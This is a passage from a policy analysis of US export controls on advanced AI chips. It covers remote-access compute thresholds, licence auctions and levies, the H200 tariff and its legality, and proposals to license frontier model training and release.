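The November rule applies to data centres as well as sellers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a domestic transfer of the chips, and that such a transfer needs authorisation. A data centre that lawfully bought chips for local customers may therefore need a licence before it rents enough of them to a Chinese company, even though the chips do not move.

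It is uncertain whether BIS has the power to do this. It used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, because the provider did not ship anything to the user. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it clearer authority but has not become law. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. If a court agreed, companies could have reorganised their business around a number with no legal force.

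The 12 million TPP can be at one site or spread over "linked data centres", separate sites that their operators connect to share resources and workloads as a single system. BIS exempts compute that a data centre supplies only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users, if the exporter reports the arrangement. The exemption does not cover systems that also generate new content. A Chinese online shop could use 2,000 rented H100s to choose which shoes to show its customers, but it would lose the exemption if the same system also wrote product descriptions.

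Data centres that already supplied a "significant" amount of compute to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS's procedure allows up to 90 days for a decision, and longer if the clock stops, so a data centre that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not define "significant" for this purpose, though it apparently had the 12 million TPP figure in mind.

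A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion unusually high there. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight also describes a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved organisations.

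The exemption for American buyers lets an American cloud company equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but the company still needs one to rent more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies from restricted countries. A Malaysian competitor needs a licence just to buy the chips. BIS also abolished the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, so even a modest purchase by a Malaysian university now appears to need a licence.

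According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. An investor in Vietnam or Mexico therefore cannot know which countries will be on the list when a new data centre opens.

WilmerHale reads BIS's statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Such disagreement matters more under case-by-case review than under a quota, because the departments that review applications could interpret the rule more loosely or more strictly than its drafters intended. The threshold may also change, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the 12 million figure and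 the method of adding up linked sites.

### Splitting orders to stay under a limit

A buyer who wants more than a limit allows can try placing several smaller orders. BIS anticipated this in the Diffusion Rule by applying the small-order exception's limit of 26.9 million TPP to each chip owner's combined purchases from all sellers. The buyer had to certify that the new order would leave it under the limit, and the seller had to tell BIS about shipments of more than 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. BIS also barred sales through distributors under this exception.

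These measures would have stopped an honest company from ordering 1,700 chips from each of five sellers. They would have done less against a smuggler who secretly controlled ten companies, because each company could have certified its own purchases and received 1,700 chips a year. BIS would have had the notices but would have needed an investigation to discover that the same smuggler controlled all ten buyers. A small staff can easily add up orders, but finding out who owns a shell company requires the kind of intelligence work that defenders of case-by-case review have in mind.

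Under the November rule, splitting would mean renting from several unconnected data centres. How much this helps depends on the customer's purpose. At full speed for 90 days, 750 H100s could perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, around 6 per cent of the 10^26 at which the Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights. A developer would need at least 17 such sites working together to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the operators connected their sites, they would probably become linked data centres, and BIS would count them together.

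Running a finished model doesn't require linked sites, because each site can keep its own copy and answer requests independently. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s in each of 17 unrelated data centres, nearly 12,000 in total, without reaching the threshold at any of them. Counting linked sites together therefore works better against large training runs than against large-scale use. BIS could close the gap by counting each customer's compute worldwide, but it would have to collect the figures itself, because data centre operators don't know what their customers rent elsewhere.

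A data centre can also use chips that do not count towards the 12 million TPP. The total includes only chips in the controlled categories, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just outside them.

### How limits age

BIS set most of the Diffusion Rule's limits in total processing performance (TPP) instead of numbers of chips, so officials don't have to revise them as chips become more powerful. If a new chip is twice as powerful as an H100, the country cap allows 25,000 of them instead of 50,000. A cap of 50,000 chips would have allowed twice as much computing power.

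Yet a fixed compute limit also becomes more restrictive as the industry grows. BIS noted in the Diffusion Rule that leading developers were increasing the scale of their models several times over each year, so it set the allocation for nationally validated companies to rise eightfold in two years. It did not raise the country cap. In early 2025 the cap for a country was about a quarter larger than the allocation for one validated company there. By 2027 it would have been less than a sixth of that allocation. Ordinary buyers would have fallen further behind, which BIS may have intended, since it wanted the caps to push companies towards validation.

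Better algorithms have the opposite effect. BIS acknowledged that developers of closed models had found ways to get more capability from the same compute. If that continues, the models a customer can train or run on 750 H100s will improve every year, and a threshold that is strict in 2026 could be lax by 2030. A regulator would have to lower the threshold to keep the risk constant, but raise it to keep it a fixed distance below the largest clusters.

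Limits for individual chips also become outdated. Since the 2023 revision, a score of 4,800 has been enough on its own to require a licence, and an H100 scores more than three times that. When the US government decided to allow some sales of such chips to China, BIS kept the licence requirement at the old level and added a higher limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review. This is a sensible way to update a regime, because officials still see all the sales while treating some more leniently. It also shows that thresholds can be changed as easily for political reasons as for technical ones.

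The usual remedy for outdated limits is to schedule revisions in advance. BIS planned to review the Diffusion Rule's allocations every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, but declined to publish figures beyond 2027 because security needs and the industry were changing too quickly. Frequent revision makes a limit more accurate but harder to plan around. A data centre that opened in 2026 would have known its allowance less than two years ahead.

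Another remedy is to tie the limit to a benchmark that changes automatically. BIS's control on model weights exempted any closed model less capable than the best model whose weights were already public, so the exemption would have widened with each stronger open release. But someone has to decide which model is more capable. BIS gave that task to the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, which would have had to compare models on a range of tests and defend the result against companies with much at stake.

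### What a seller has to know

The 12 million TPP trigger is exact, but it applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of how the data centre will use the chips. BIS treats a company as knowing something if it had reason to know it, so officials have to judge what the company should have noticed.

A seller has to ask whether any of the data centre's customers are directly or indirectly Chinese-owned or controlled. This can be hard to find out, because control can depend on voting rights or contracts that don't appear in a list of shareholders. Holland & Knight notes that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one, so the seller may also have to find out who the data centre's customers work for or supply.

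If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, according to both WilmerHale and Holland & Knight, which removes the seller's advantage in not asking. But National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a refusal as a red flag that the seller must resolve before proceeding, which suggests that other evidence might be enough. So lawyers who read the same rule in the same month could give a seller slightly different advice on when it may ship.

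BIS also claims that part of this duty is old. It says that an earlier rule required a licence when a Chinese company bought the chips or was the main remote user of a data centre, using more than half of its compute, and that companies that broke this rule should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. Whether or not BIS is right, companies that thought they had followed the published text now have to consider whether to report themselves.

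Presumptions also help when a number is exact but hard to verify. A chip factory that receives a design from an unfamiliar company may not be able to tell how the finished chip will perform or where it will go. BIS therefore presumes that certain advanced chips are AI chips that need a licence, unless the designer has "approved" or "authorised" status or the manufacturer can rebut the presumption in another way. The November rule removed some of the other ways to rebut it. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised, so those without approved status face immediate disruption even if their chips are harmless.

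A presumption saves officials time by making companies prove their case. It also encourages sellers to be cautious, because a seller loses only one order by turning away a harmless data centre but may face prosecution for supplying a dangerous one. Many sellers will probably refuse customers just because their ownership is complicated. Those refusals will not appear in BIS's licensing statistics, because nobody will have applied for a licence.

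## The case for charging for licences or auctioning them

A quota fixes how many chips may be exported, but someone must still decide who gets them, and the recipients profit from the shortage the government created. Economists who favour charging for licences want the government to collect that profit, partly for the revenue but mainly because they think companies would then have less reason to court officials.

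### What a scarce licence is worth

Suppose the US government licenses 100,000 chips for a country whose companies want many more. Each chip sells for $30,000 but is worth $40,000 to the buyers. The scarcity rent is then 100,000 × $10,000, or $1 billion. The buyers get the rent if the seller keeps its price at $30,000, and the seller gets it if it raises the price to $40,000. The quantity is realistic. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US apparently allowed each approved Chinese buyer up to 100,000 chips.

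A 25 per cent levy on the $30,000 price comes to $7,500 per chip, or $750 million in total. The remaining $250 million is still well worth lobbying for.

The levy takes most of the rent in this example only because of the numbers used. If the chips were worth $35,000, no buyer would pay $37,500 with the levy included, and the government would collect nothing unless the seller cut its price. If they were worth $60,000, the levy would leave $2.25 billion of the rent uncollected. To set the right rate, officials would have to know what the chips are worth to buyers, who have good reason to understate it. In an auction, buyers who bid less than the chips are worth to them risk being outbid.

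### Krueger's argument about waste

Anne Krueger argued in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) that companies competing for import licences can spend as much trying to win them as the licences are worth. If twenty companies have an equal chance of winning a licence worth $1 million, each can rationally spend up to $50,000 to win it. If they all do, they spend $1 million on lobbyists, lawyers and travel, which produces nothing for the country. A tariff that cut imports as much as the licences did would avoid this waste.

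Krueger found that the way businesses competed for import licences depended on how officials allocated them. When officials gave licences in proportion to factory capacity, companies built factories they did not need. When they divided licences among all applicants, too many small importers entered the trade. When officials chose who got them, businesses made trips to the capital, moved their offices there, hired officials' relatives or paid bribes. Krueger thought even bribes waste resources, because people spend years studying and waiting for government jobs that let them collect bribes.

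Her model makes the size of the waste precise. People can farm, distribute imports or chase licences, and they move into the import business until the average income there, counting those who chase licences and fail, equals the farm wage *w*. Let *M* be the quantity of imports, *p* the margin on distributing each unit, *D* the number of people needed to distribute them and *R* the number chasing licences. Then

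*pM* = *w*(*D* + *R*).

The rent is the margin minus the wages of the people who do the distributing, or *pM* − *wD*. This equals *wR*, the wages of people who could have been farming.

Krueger estimated that all rents in India in 1964 totalled 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 per cent of national income. Import licences accounted for 10.3 billion of this. A government committee had found that licences were worth between 100 and 500 per cent of their face value, but Krueger, to be cautious, valued them at 75 per cent of the value of imports.

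For Turkey in 1968, she had prices for goods making up about a tenth of imports. They cost 547 million lira at the border and 1,443 million after duties and charges, and wholesalers sold them for 3,568 million. After allowing wholesalers a 50 per cent markup, she attributed the remaining 1,404 million, about 2.6 times the border value, to the licences. Imports came to 6 per cent of national income, so applying the same ratio to all of them put rents from import licences at about 15 per cent of Turkey's national product.

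These estimates measure what the licences were worth, and Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) stresses that this is only an upper bound on what companies spent to get them. The same caution applies to *Rent Seeking in India* (Mohammad and Whalley, 1984), because it assumed that the cost of rent-seeking equals the rents. It put that cost at 30 to 45 per cent of India's national product for 1980–81, counting controls on capital, goods and labour as well as trade.

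That assumption probably fails for AI chips, because it requires many competitors with a real chance of winning, and very few companies design chips that Chinese buyers want. A company that expects to get most of the licences anyway does not need to spend their full value on lobbying. Krueger called this case a dilemma, because a government can reduce the waste by restricting who may compete, but then it openly favours a few companies. With chips, Nvidia keeping the rent may be a larger problem than Nvidia spending it on lobbyists.

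### Five ways to allocate the same licences

| Method | Who gets the rent | Who gets the chips | How companies compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | The earliest applicants | The earliest applicants | By filing early |
| Lottery | The winners | Random applicants, unless winners can resell | By filing many applications |
| Official choice | The companies officials pick | The companies officials pick | By lobbying |
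| Auction | The government, if enough companies bid | The highest bidders | By bidding |
| Tradable permits | The first holders, or the government if it auctions the permits | Whoever pays most for a permit | By lobbying for free permits, then by trading |

The country caps in the AI Diffusion Rule would have been filled first come, first served. A buyer with its finances ready in January would have had priority over a hospital that needed chips in October.

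A lottery is harder to corrupt, but it can give chips to buyers who value them less. Suppose half the applicants for the 100,000 chips value them at $40,000 each and half at $34,000. A lottery without resale gives each group about 50,000 chips, and the total gain over the $30,000 price is $700 million, compared with $1 billion if the first group got them all. If winners can resell, the chips end up with the buyers who value them most, but people with no use for chips will enter the draw.

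The United States gave away radio spectrum licences before it began auctioning them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) first chose licence holders in hearings, where rival applicants argued over who deserved a frequency. In the 1980s it switched to lotteries for mobile-phone licences and received nearly 400,000 applications. One group of investors won the licence for Cape Cod in 1989 and soon sold it to a telephone company for $41 million. Congress authorised auctions in 1993, and an auction of 99 large regional licences that ended in March 1995 raised about $7 billion for the Treasury.

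Auctions can also go badly. In 1996 the FCC let smaller companies pay for spectrum in instalments. One of them, NextWave, bid about $4.7 billion and went bankrupt two years later, and the spectrum sat largely unused while the FCC fought in court to get it back. In New Zealand's first spectrum auctions, in 1990, the winner paid the second-highest bid and the government set no minimum price, so one company that bid NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6. An office that auctioned chip licences would want payment in advance and a minimum price.

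New Zealand also sold import licences by tender during the 1980s. Officials learned from the winning premiums how much each quota raised domestic prices, which helped them as they replaced quotas with tariffs. A chip licensing office could likewise learn from each year's licence prices how much its limit was costing buyers. BIS now hears about that cost mainly from companies that want the limit raised.

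Auctioning chip licences poses a problem that auctioning spectrum does not, because the holder of a chip licence may have to buy from Nvidia, while the owner of a spectrum licence can buy equipment from several manufacturers. If Nvidia knows that buyers value a chip at $40,000, it can charge that much and make the licences worthless. The auction would then raise almost nothing and Nvidia would keep the billion. Selling the licences to chip designers instead of buyers would avoid this, but with only two or three bidders the price could still be low. A levy on sales works better than an auction against a dominant seller, because the government collects more when the seller raises its price.

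### Setting a price or setting a quantity

A government that charges for licences can fix the fee and let companies buy as many as they want, or fix the number and let the price adjust. If officials knew exactly what chips were worth and what harm they did, both methods would give the same result. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out which method is better when officials are uncertain.

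His model concerns something that society wants more of, such as clean air. For compute controls, the equivalent is compute kept away from risky buyers. Withholding more of it has a benefit, the harm avoided, and a cost, the value that buyers lose. Officials are unsure about the cost. Weitzman's measure of how much better a price does than a quantity is

Δ = σ²(*B″* + *C″*) / 2(*C″*)²,

where σ² is the officials' uncertainty about marginal cost, *C″* is how quickly the marginal cost rises, and *B″*, which is negative, is how quickly the marginal benefit falls. Officials should fix the quantity if the benefit curves more sharply than the cost. With *C″* = 1 and *B″* = −3, Δ is −σ², and the quantity wins. With *B″* = −0.5, it is +0.25σ², and the price wins.

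Suppose officials believe that harm rises steeply once a group of countries has more than a million chips. They set a fee of $10,000 per chip because they expect buyers to take 900,000 at that price. Then a new AI product makes the chips more profitable, and buyers take 1.3 million. If officials had capped licences at one million instead, the price of a licence would have risen but the number of chips would have stayed within the limit. But if every chip does the same harm, worth say $5,000, officials should charge $5,000 and let buyers decide how many to buy. Officials then don't have to guess the right number, because a company will buy a chip only if it gains more than the harm the chip does to others.

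Weitzman's examples of steep curves include the amount of pollution that makes a river unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's attack. The second is close to the military worry about chips. He also found that a price becomes more attractive when there are many independent producers, because each adjusts to its own costs.

In the basic model, uncertainty about benefits does not affect the choice between setting a price and setting a quantity. Weitzman shows in a footnote that if costs and benefits rise and fall together, this uncertainty strengthens the case for setting a quantity. They seem likely to do so for compute, because better algorithms make each chip more valuable to an honest company and more useful to a weapons programme. Buyers facing a fixed fee would then want more chips just as the chips became more dangerous.

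Nobody has measured how harm depends on the amount of compute. Harm may rise steeply with the compute used for training, if a model becomes dangerous only above a certain size, and more gradually with the compute used to run finished models, where each extra chip serves a few more users. That would favour a cap on large clusters and a fee for smaller purchases. Weitzman's comparison matters less if officials can change the fee quickly, but companies would then lose the predictability they want from a fixed rule.

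Auctioning a fixed number of licences keeps the cap and lets bidding decide which companies get the chips. Letting companies trade the licences afterwards can make matters worse. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's analysis and concludes that fixed quantities can be more efficient than tradable ones if the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. Chips are not perfect substitutes, because a thousand of them at a company that works for the Chinese army are more dangerous than a thousand at a Brazilian bank. If both held licences and the bank sold its own to the other company, the total number of chips would stay the same but the danger would rise.

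### Proposals for tradable compute permits

The most ambitious proposal is in *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project calls "Plan A" and presents as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments agree to delay AI that far exceeds human ability until 2040. Under the permit scheme, quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), countries cap their total production of compute and robots, auction permits and let companies trade them. The revenue pays for a "Citizen's Dividend". According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan, only 8 per cent of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036–37.

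Plan A fits the safety problem better than a fee would, because governments set the total amount of compute directly. They also collect the rent. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares the scheme to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, and considers it harder to evade than an ordinary tax because a company has to pay before it builds anything. It also notes that the scheme spreads only the proceeds and leaves ownership concentrated. A permit auction could even concentrate compute further, since the richest companies can bid the most.

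Enforcement is the plan's weak point. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that it depends on declarations and hardware changes covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute. The project concedes that many of the necessary verification systems do not exist, and that work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. A high permit price would make enforcement harder, because owners would save more by not declaring their chips. People who depended on the dividend could also put political pressure on the government over how many permits it sold.

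*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a more limited scheme to reduce energy use and help smaller companies compete. A regulator would hand out free yearly allowances for the power used in running AI models for customers. Companies that used less than their allowance could sell the rest or save it for later. Training would be exempt, because Bornstein and Bedi think capping it would be unrealistic and damage research.

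In their model, a company chooses the number of operations, *x*, to minimise the sum of a loss that falls as 1/*x^k* and a cost of *a* per operation. Without the scheme, it performs (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) operations. If each operation also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold for *b*, it performs (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)), which is always fewer. With *k* = 1 and *b* equal to 44 per cent of *a*, the number of operations falls by a sixth.

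The result depends on allowances having a positive price. Bornstein and Bedi would give each company an allowance equal to its output, measured in operations, multiplied by an energy benchmark and an adjustment factor. A company that computes more would therefore get more allowances, and nothing fixes the total. If regulators issued too many, the price would drop to zero and the effect would disappear. Krueger described the same incentive to expand fifty years earlier, when companies built spare factories to qualify for import licences. Bornstein and Bedi leave this incentive out of their model by treating each company's allowance as given.

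Plan A is the better of the two designs for limiting danger, because it has a real cap and sells the permits. But it is part of a scenario and leaves the hard details open, such as who may bid, how many permits one company may hold and whether a permit can move between countries. A government could start more modestly with exports, by auctioning a fixed number of chips among buyers it had already cleared and allowing resale only within that group.

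### The 15 per cent share and the 25 per cent tariff

The US government has started to charge for chip exports, but it has never held an auction. It first did so for the H20, which Nvidia had been unable to sell to China since April 2025. Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration assured Nvidia three months later that it could resume shipments. Lewis (2026) writes in *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* that the administration approved sales in August in exchange for 15 per cent of the proceeds. AMD accepted the same terms for its comparable chip.

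The government never put this arrangement into a regulation. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 per cent or more of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter to October 2025, 15 per cent of which would be about $7.5 million.

The second arrangement concerned the more powerful H200. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China and that 25 per cent would go to the United States. The government did not collect this as a share of revenue. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes two measures issued a day apart in January 2026 that produced the same result:

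1. BIS required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export to China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States first.
2. Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, with exemptions for chips that stay in the country for uses such as US data centres, research, start-ups and government agencies.

An H200 shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai therefore crosses the Pacific twice and incurs the tariff when it arrives in the United States. A covered chip bound for Germany also incurs it if it passes through the United States, but not if it is shipped directly.

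The tariff covers chips in only two narrow performance ranges. The first, 14,000 to 17,500 TPP with memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, includes Nvidia's H200. The second, 20,800 to 21,100 TPP with bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes per second, includes AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's older H100 has about the same TPP as the H200 but slower memory, so it qualifies for case-by-case review and is not subject to the tariff.

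Lewis cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the tariff would raise $6.5 billion, or 0.13 per cent of US tax revenue. Raising that much would require $26 billion of taxed chip sales. In July 2026 the head of BIS told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, and had stopped shipping them by mid-November. If the tariff applied to the full price of all those chips, it raised $600 million.

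### Whether the charges are legal

Two US laws are obstacles to charging for export licences. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for submitting, processing or considering a licence application, which rules out even a modest fee to pay for more reviewers. The Constitution also provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State."

The 15 per cent share is hard to reconcile with either the Act's ban on fees or the constitutional ban on export taxes. Companies had to accept the share to get their licences, though a defender could argue that the Act bans only application fees and that a share of later sales is something else. The constitutional ban has no exception for taxes that the exporter agrees to pay. Calling the payment a charge for a service would not help much. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exports because the government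 based it on the value of the cargo, which had little to do with the harbour services an exporter used. A percentage of chip revenue has the same defect. When reporters asked about the deal in August 2025, the White House said that the Commerce Department was still working out its legality.

The tariff is the government's better answer. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, and the administration relied on Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. The importer owes the tariff when the chip enters the country, wherever it goes next.

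Critics reply that the tariff is in effect an export tax. The chips enter the United States only because BIS requires the test, and most chips that stay are exempt, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that leave again. Mayer Brown says the tariff "essentially implements" the president's promise about sales to China. Lewis calls the method ingenious but legally dubious, and thinks a court challenge could derail the whole deal.

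According to Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Trump first wanted 50 per cent of Nvidia's profits on H200 sales to China. Meeks said that Nvidia's general counsel objected and that the administration then devised the import tariff. Meeks is a political opponent of the president and was giving his own account of the counsel's testimony. If he is right, a court would have strong evidence that the tariff was meant to tax exports, although it might still decide that only the tariff's legal form matters.

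The courts may never rule on this, because Nvidia, which pays the tariff and has the clearest right to sue, could win and then find that the administration stops granting licences. Congress could settle whether application fees are allowed by amending the 2018 Act. It could not authorise an export tax without a constitutional amendment, and an auction of export licences would probably face the same objection, since the winning bid is also a payment for permission to export. Charging for a licence to train a model or run a data centre inside the country is legally easier because nothing is exported.

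### Screening the bidders first

A high bid shows that a buyer wants the chips badly, but not how the buyer will use them. A weapons laboratory may outbid a hospital because it has nowhere else to buy. Supporters of auctions answer that officials can first check each company's ownership, security and customers, and allow only those that pass to bid. Officials would then no longer choose among acceptable buyers, which is where favouritism is hardest to detect.

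This works only as well as the screening does, and an auction can make screening mistakes worse. Suppose officials clear 100 companies to compete for 20 equal licences, and five of the 100 secretly buy for forbidden users. A lottery would give one licence to such a company on average. If those five are willing to pay the most, an auction would give all five a licence. Officials could reduce the risk by limiting how much each company can buy and inspecting the winners, and they should look more closely at companies that bid high.

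The other objection is that a government that earns money from licences has a reason to grant them. Lewis reports that CNAS, a Washington think tank, expects the H200 and MI325X to have a better chance of approval than other eligible chips because the government collects the tariff on them. According to Mayer Brown, Congress's budget for 2026 set aside at least $10 million to enforce the restrictions on the use of advanced chips. A single quarter's tariff may have been worth up to sixty times as much.

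There is little evidence so far that revenue has driven approvals. H200 exports were still minimal six months after the tariff began, though either Beijing's import restrictions or caution in Washington could explain that. The tariff revenue goes to the Treasury, so BIS's reviewers gain nothing by approving a sale, but they answer to a president who has publicly promised the money.

Auctioning a fixed number of licences makes this motive much weaker. Under the 25 per cent levy in the earlier example, refusing a sale of 10,000 chips costs the government $75 million. In an auction where companies pay what they bid, a refused company's licences would go to the next bidder. If the refused company had offered $10,000 per chip and the next one offers $9,500, the refusal costs $5 million. Officials could be strict about individual buyers with little loss of revenue, but a government short of money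 could still sell more licences the following year.

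## The case for licensing training runs and model releases

Export licences, whether free or paid, don't limit what American developers train at home. A few states require reports or published safety plans, but no US law requires permission to train or release a model. Supporters of licensing want to require it because they expect fines and lawsuits to be inadequate for the worst harms.

### Harms that a penalty cannot undo

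Most products go on sale without prior approval. If a toaster catches fire, its owner can sue, the manufacturer pays, and other manufacturers take more care. This works only if money can make up for the harm, the manufacturer has enough to pay, and someone can trace the harm to the product. All three conditions could fail if a model helped a terrorist group make a pathogen.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and that the developer is worth $50 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is $500 million. It gains from the release if it expects to earn more than that. A larger fine would make no difference, because the company could not pay it. An official who has to approve the release first can weigh the full $5 billion.

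Some releases are also irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, but if it publishes the weights or someone steals them, other people can keep copies that the company can't switch off.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is an early and widely cited version of this argument. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper argues that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use, and that its abilities can then spread quickly. It calls for governments to set and enforce safety standards and to require developers to register and report.

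"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposed licensing as one option for enforcement and an authority that finds and punishes violations as another. The paper was more tentative about licensing training than release, and referred to licensing "the deployment and potentially the development" of frontier models. It defined these as highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety, but acknowledged that this definition was too imprecise to put into law.

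The argument from irreversible harm seems to support approval in advance only if the harm is severe, reasonably likely and impossible to compensate for. If a model gives bad tax advice, the ordinary courts can deal with it.

### Proposals for three kinds of licence

Smith (2024), then a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, turned the general case into a legal design in which governments could license the data centre, the training run and the release (*Licensing Frontier AI Development*). Microsoft, for example, would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

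Smith also considered a single licence at release, which a developer could get only by showing that it had trained the model safely. That would be simpler to run, but Smith wanted requirements at every stage because the model could be stolen before release.

Two other works from 2024 started from the approval of medicines. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell asked whether frontier AI would suit "approval regulation", in which a company must run experiments on its product and the government bases its licensing decision partly on the results. They thought the approach would fit poorly if regulators simply copied it. Cole Salvador was more hopeful in *Certified Safe*. He proposed requiring only the largest projects to get approval, once before large-scale training and again before deployment.

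The campaign group ControlAI attached numbers to the idea. In ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up would become regulators and grant three licences:

| Licence | Who would need it | Trigger | Approximate scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers | 10^25 FLOP | 3,300 H100s for 90 days |
| Compute | Cloud companies and data centres | 10^17 FLOP per second | 100 H100s |
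| Application | Companies building on a licensed model | Any application, with automatic approval if it adds no significant capability | No compute limit |

If chips run at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, as the scale for training assumes, a data centre with 100 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10^25 operations. The compute licence would therefore cover many operators that could never complete a licensable training run alone. ControlAI's reason for including them is that a developer could otherwise spread a run over dozens of small data centres, whose operators would not have to identify their customers. The drawback is that many organisations, including universities, would need licences. The US threshold of November 2026 is higher, at about 750 H100s, and applies only to restricted customers.

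### How an application would proceed

Smith and ControlAI leave much of the procedure open, but their proposals together give enough detail to follow one application through the process. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 400 billion weights on 16 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the run needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.6 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is almost four times ControlAI's threshold.

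Checking whether the developer needs a licence is mostly arithmetic. The run would use about 12,500 H100s for 90 days, and the official can compare the developer's figures with the data centre's, because ControlAI would require data centres to track their hardware and identify their customers. The official must also be able to tell whether two supposedly separate runs are parts of the same one.

The developer would then benefit from consulting the regulator before applying, as drug companies often meet the FDA before a trial. They could agree which dangers to test for and which results would stop the run. The official has the much harder task of judging what a model might be able to do before it exists. Results from smaller models help, but Anderljung and colleagues argue for regulation partly because models can develop abilities that nobody predicted.

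ControlAI would require applicants for a training licence to have a detailed plan for reducing risk, including a procedure for shutting down a system that turns out to be too dangerous. Smith would add secure buildings and hardware, limits on who can access the weights, and a programme for detecting disloyal staff. An official with a background in computer security can inspect most of this, but judging whether a shutdown procedure would work in an emergency takes someone who has seen one tried.

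During training, the developer would test the model regularly and report the results. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on the development process. But an official still has to decide whether a worrying result justifies halting the run. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, keeping 12,500 of them idle for a week costs $4.2 million, so the official needs to understand the result within days and be confident enough to act on it.

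To release a model, the developer would submit its final test results and reports from outside experts who had tried to make the model misbehave. If the testers found no danger, the official must judge whether they looked hard enough. Anderljung and colleagues describe a range of possible decisions, from unrestricted release to no release, with extra safeguards in between. An official could reasonably ask for much stronger evidence before a developer publishes weights than before it offers access through its own servers.

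Refusing a licence after training is awkward because the developer has already spent about $54 million on chip rental alone and will press hard for approval. The refusal also needs terms on storage and internal use, because the model already exists. ControlAI would let its proposed regulator revoke licences, delete systems and seek prosecution. Refusal before training costs the developer far less, which is a good argument for requiring a licence at that point, even though officials know less then.

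Some of ControlAI's grounds for refusal would be very hard to apply. It would forbid AI systems to surpass human intelligence "in general tasks" but names no test for this. It would also forbid AI systems to improve or develop other AI systems. Taken literally, that would stop a developer from using an AI coding assistant to work on its next model.

Developers would still have duties after receiving a licence. Smith proposes that they monitor a released model's inputs and outputs, because testers are likely to miss some dangers. Anderljung and colleagues propose repeating the risk assessment when someone discovers an important new ability in the model. An official would then have to judge whether the discovery is serious enough to withdraw a product that people already depend on.

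### What could replace a clinical trial

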